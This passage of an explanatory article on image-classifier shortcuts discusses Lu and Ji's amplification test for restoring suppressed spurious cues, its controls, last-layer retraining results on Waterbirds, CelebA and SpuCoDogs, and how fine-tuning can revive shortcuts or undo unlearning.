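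ART also uses each image's true label to choose which direction to amplify, but that label isn't available when a network classifies a new picture. When Lu and Ji used the predicted label instead, the average drop fell from 16.5 to 13.2 points on Waterbirds, from 32.2 to 25.5 on CelebA and from 28.3 to 18.5 on SpuCoDogs. The effect therefore doesn't require the true labels, though it is weaker without them.

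Lu and Ji amplified random directions to test whether any disturbance would lower accuracy. The average drop was at most 0.1 points. Directions estimated after shuffling the cue labels lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.2 points on average. However, random directions are a weak control. In a layer with 2,048 features, as in ResNet-50, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given set of weights, so amplifying it would hardly change the last layer's output.

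Amplifying the direction that separates the labels is a stricter control, because the last layer certainly responds to it. This lowered worst-group accuracy by 18.0 points on Waterbirds, 24.0 on CelebA and 28.0 on SpuCoDogs, about as much as ART did on two of the three. But shortcut errors changed by only 2.5, 1.5 and −1.0 points, compared with rises of 35.5, 17.6 and 25.2 under ART. A drop in worst-group accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the shortcut has returned, but much better evidence if shortcut errors also rise.

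The cue and the label are hard to separate completely. On CelebA, the average drop was 38.7 points when Lu and Ji removed nothing along the label direction (ρ = 0), but 1.9 points when they removed everything along it (ρ = 1). *An Illusion of Unlearning?* offers a possible reason. In a fully trained network, the last layer's weights for a class tend to line up with the class's average features. Removing the whole label direction may therefore remove most of what the last layer can respond to, including its response to the cue. Setting ρ = 0.5 is a compromise, and a different value would give different drops.

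Another difficulty is that Lu and Ji's networks were unusually weak to begin with. Their worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds were 11.8% for ordinary training, 50.3% for training on a balanced subset and 81.3% for DFR. Kirichenko and colleagues list 74.9%, 89.1% and 92.9%. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that balancing can match methods designed for this problem. The balanced network is the reference that the other corrections have to match, so 50.3% is a poor result, no better than guessing between two classes.

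The way Lu and Ji balanced the data could be responsible. According to *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), worst-group accuracy can depend heavily on whether researchers discard images from large groups, repeat images from small groups or give the small groups more weight. The amount of data may also have mattered, since Lu and Ji used about a tenth of the CelebA training set, which includes 66,874 photographs of men who aren't blond and 22,880 of blond women.

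Comparing accuracy drops between networks can mislead, because a network that starts with low accuracy can't drop far, as with the uncorrected network on Waterbirds. The share of starting accuracy lost is a fairer measure, and balance-and-retrain still did much better on it than adapted NegGrad+. A small drop also shows only that the shortcut can't be restored along the directions that ART tried. A nonlinear edit, or an edit to an earlier layer, might still restore it.

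### Retraining the last layer against the restored cue

Lu and Ji also used ART to repair networks already corrected with adapted NegGrad+. They retrained only the last layer, using both the ordinary responses and the restored ones. This trains the layer to give the right label even when the cue's trace is much stronger than usual.

| Data | Last layer | Worst-group accuracy | The same under ART | Shortcut errors | The same under ART |
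|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Before repair | 38.9% | 10.7% | 49.6% | 86.5% |
| Waterbirds | Retrained | 52.8% | Above 52.8% | 28.5% | 23.3% |
| CelebA | Before repair | 81.8% | 46.1% | 17.4% | 36.4% |
| CelebA | Retrained | 50.6% | 71.1% | 12.3% | 6.1% |
| SpuCoDogs | Before repair | 70.6% | 34.4% | 26.8% | 61.2% |
| SpuCoDogs | Retrained | 79.2% | 74.8% | 20.6% | 24.8% |

On Waterbirds and SpuCoDogs, the repaired networks did better on both ordinary and restored responses. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy on ordinary responses fell by 31.2 points, which would be unacceptable in most uses. The network's features for gender and hair colour overlap, so a last layer that gives less weight to gender may also lose information about hair colour. Shortcut errors still fell, so many of the new mistakes must have been of another kind.

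Success under ART is partly circular because the repair trained the last layer on the same type of edit that Lu and Ji then used to test it. The gains on ordinary responses are better evidence. The repair left the earlier layers unchanged, so it disconnected the cue from the prediction without removing it. A probe of those layers should find the cue as easily as before.

### When a restorable shortcut matters

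If a developer freezes the corrected network and uses it only on images like her test images, a restorable shortcut may never cause an error. In that case, a cue-insertion test with realistic emblems is more relevant than ART. The suppressed network in the example gives a barrel with an ordinary emblem a 27% probability of being a crate, which is too low to change the label.

Fine-tuning can bring back the shortcut's errors even if none of the new pictures contains an emblem. The suppressed network classifies the barrel with the emblem correctly only because its constant fell from −1.5 to −3. If fine-tuning raises the constant back to −1.5, that barrel's probability of being classified as a crate returns to 62%. In the decoupled network, the same change would leave this probability at 18% with or without the emblem.

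Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted*, found a similar reversal for individual images. One of their forget sets consisted of atypical aeroplane pictures from CIFAR-10, making up a tenth of the aeroplane class. After unlearning, a ResNet-18 recognised about half of them, as did a network retrained without them. They then fine-tuned both networks on the retain set only. The unlearned network's accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained network's stayed at about 50%.

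The reversal occurred with many unlearning methods, though not with typical aeroplanes, which even a retrained network recognises. Networks whose weights had moved further from the original ones resisted it better, so Siddiqui and colleagues designed more durable methods that deliberately push the weights away. The experiment shows that a network that matches a retrained network's accuracy right after unlearning may not match it later. Because the forget sets had no common cue, it doesn't show whether fine-tuning would bring back a logo shortcut.

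The new training data can also protect against a returning shortcut. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) reports that a pretrained network's bias is more likely to carry over to a new task when the cue and the label are strongly correlated in the new data and when there are few new images. Reducing the correlation in the fine-tuning data, often by only 20 percentage points, produced networks that kept most of the accuracy gained from pretraining and were about as fair as less accurate ones. A developer who passes on a corrected crate classifier could therefore include some pictures of other objects with emblems for the next user to train on. Whoever fine-tunes the network should repeat the cue-insertion test, since the earlier result may no longer hold.
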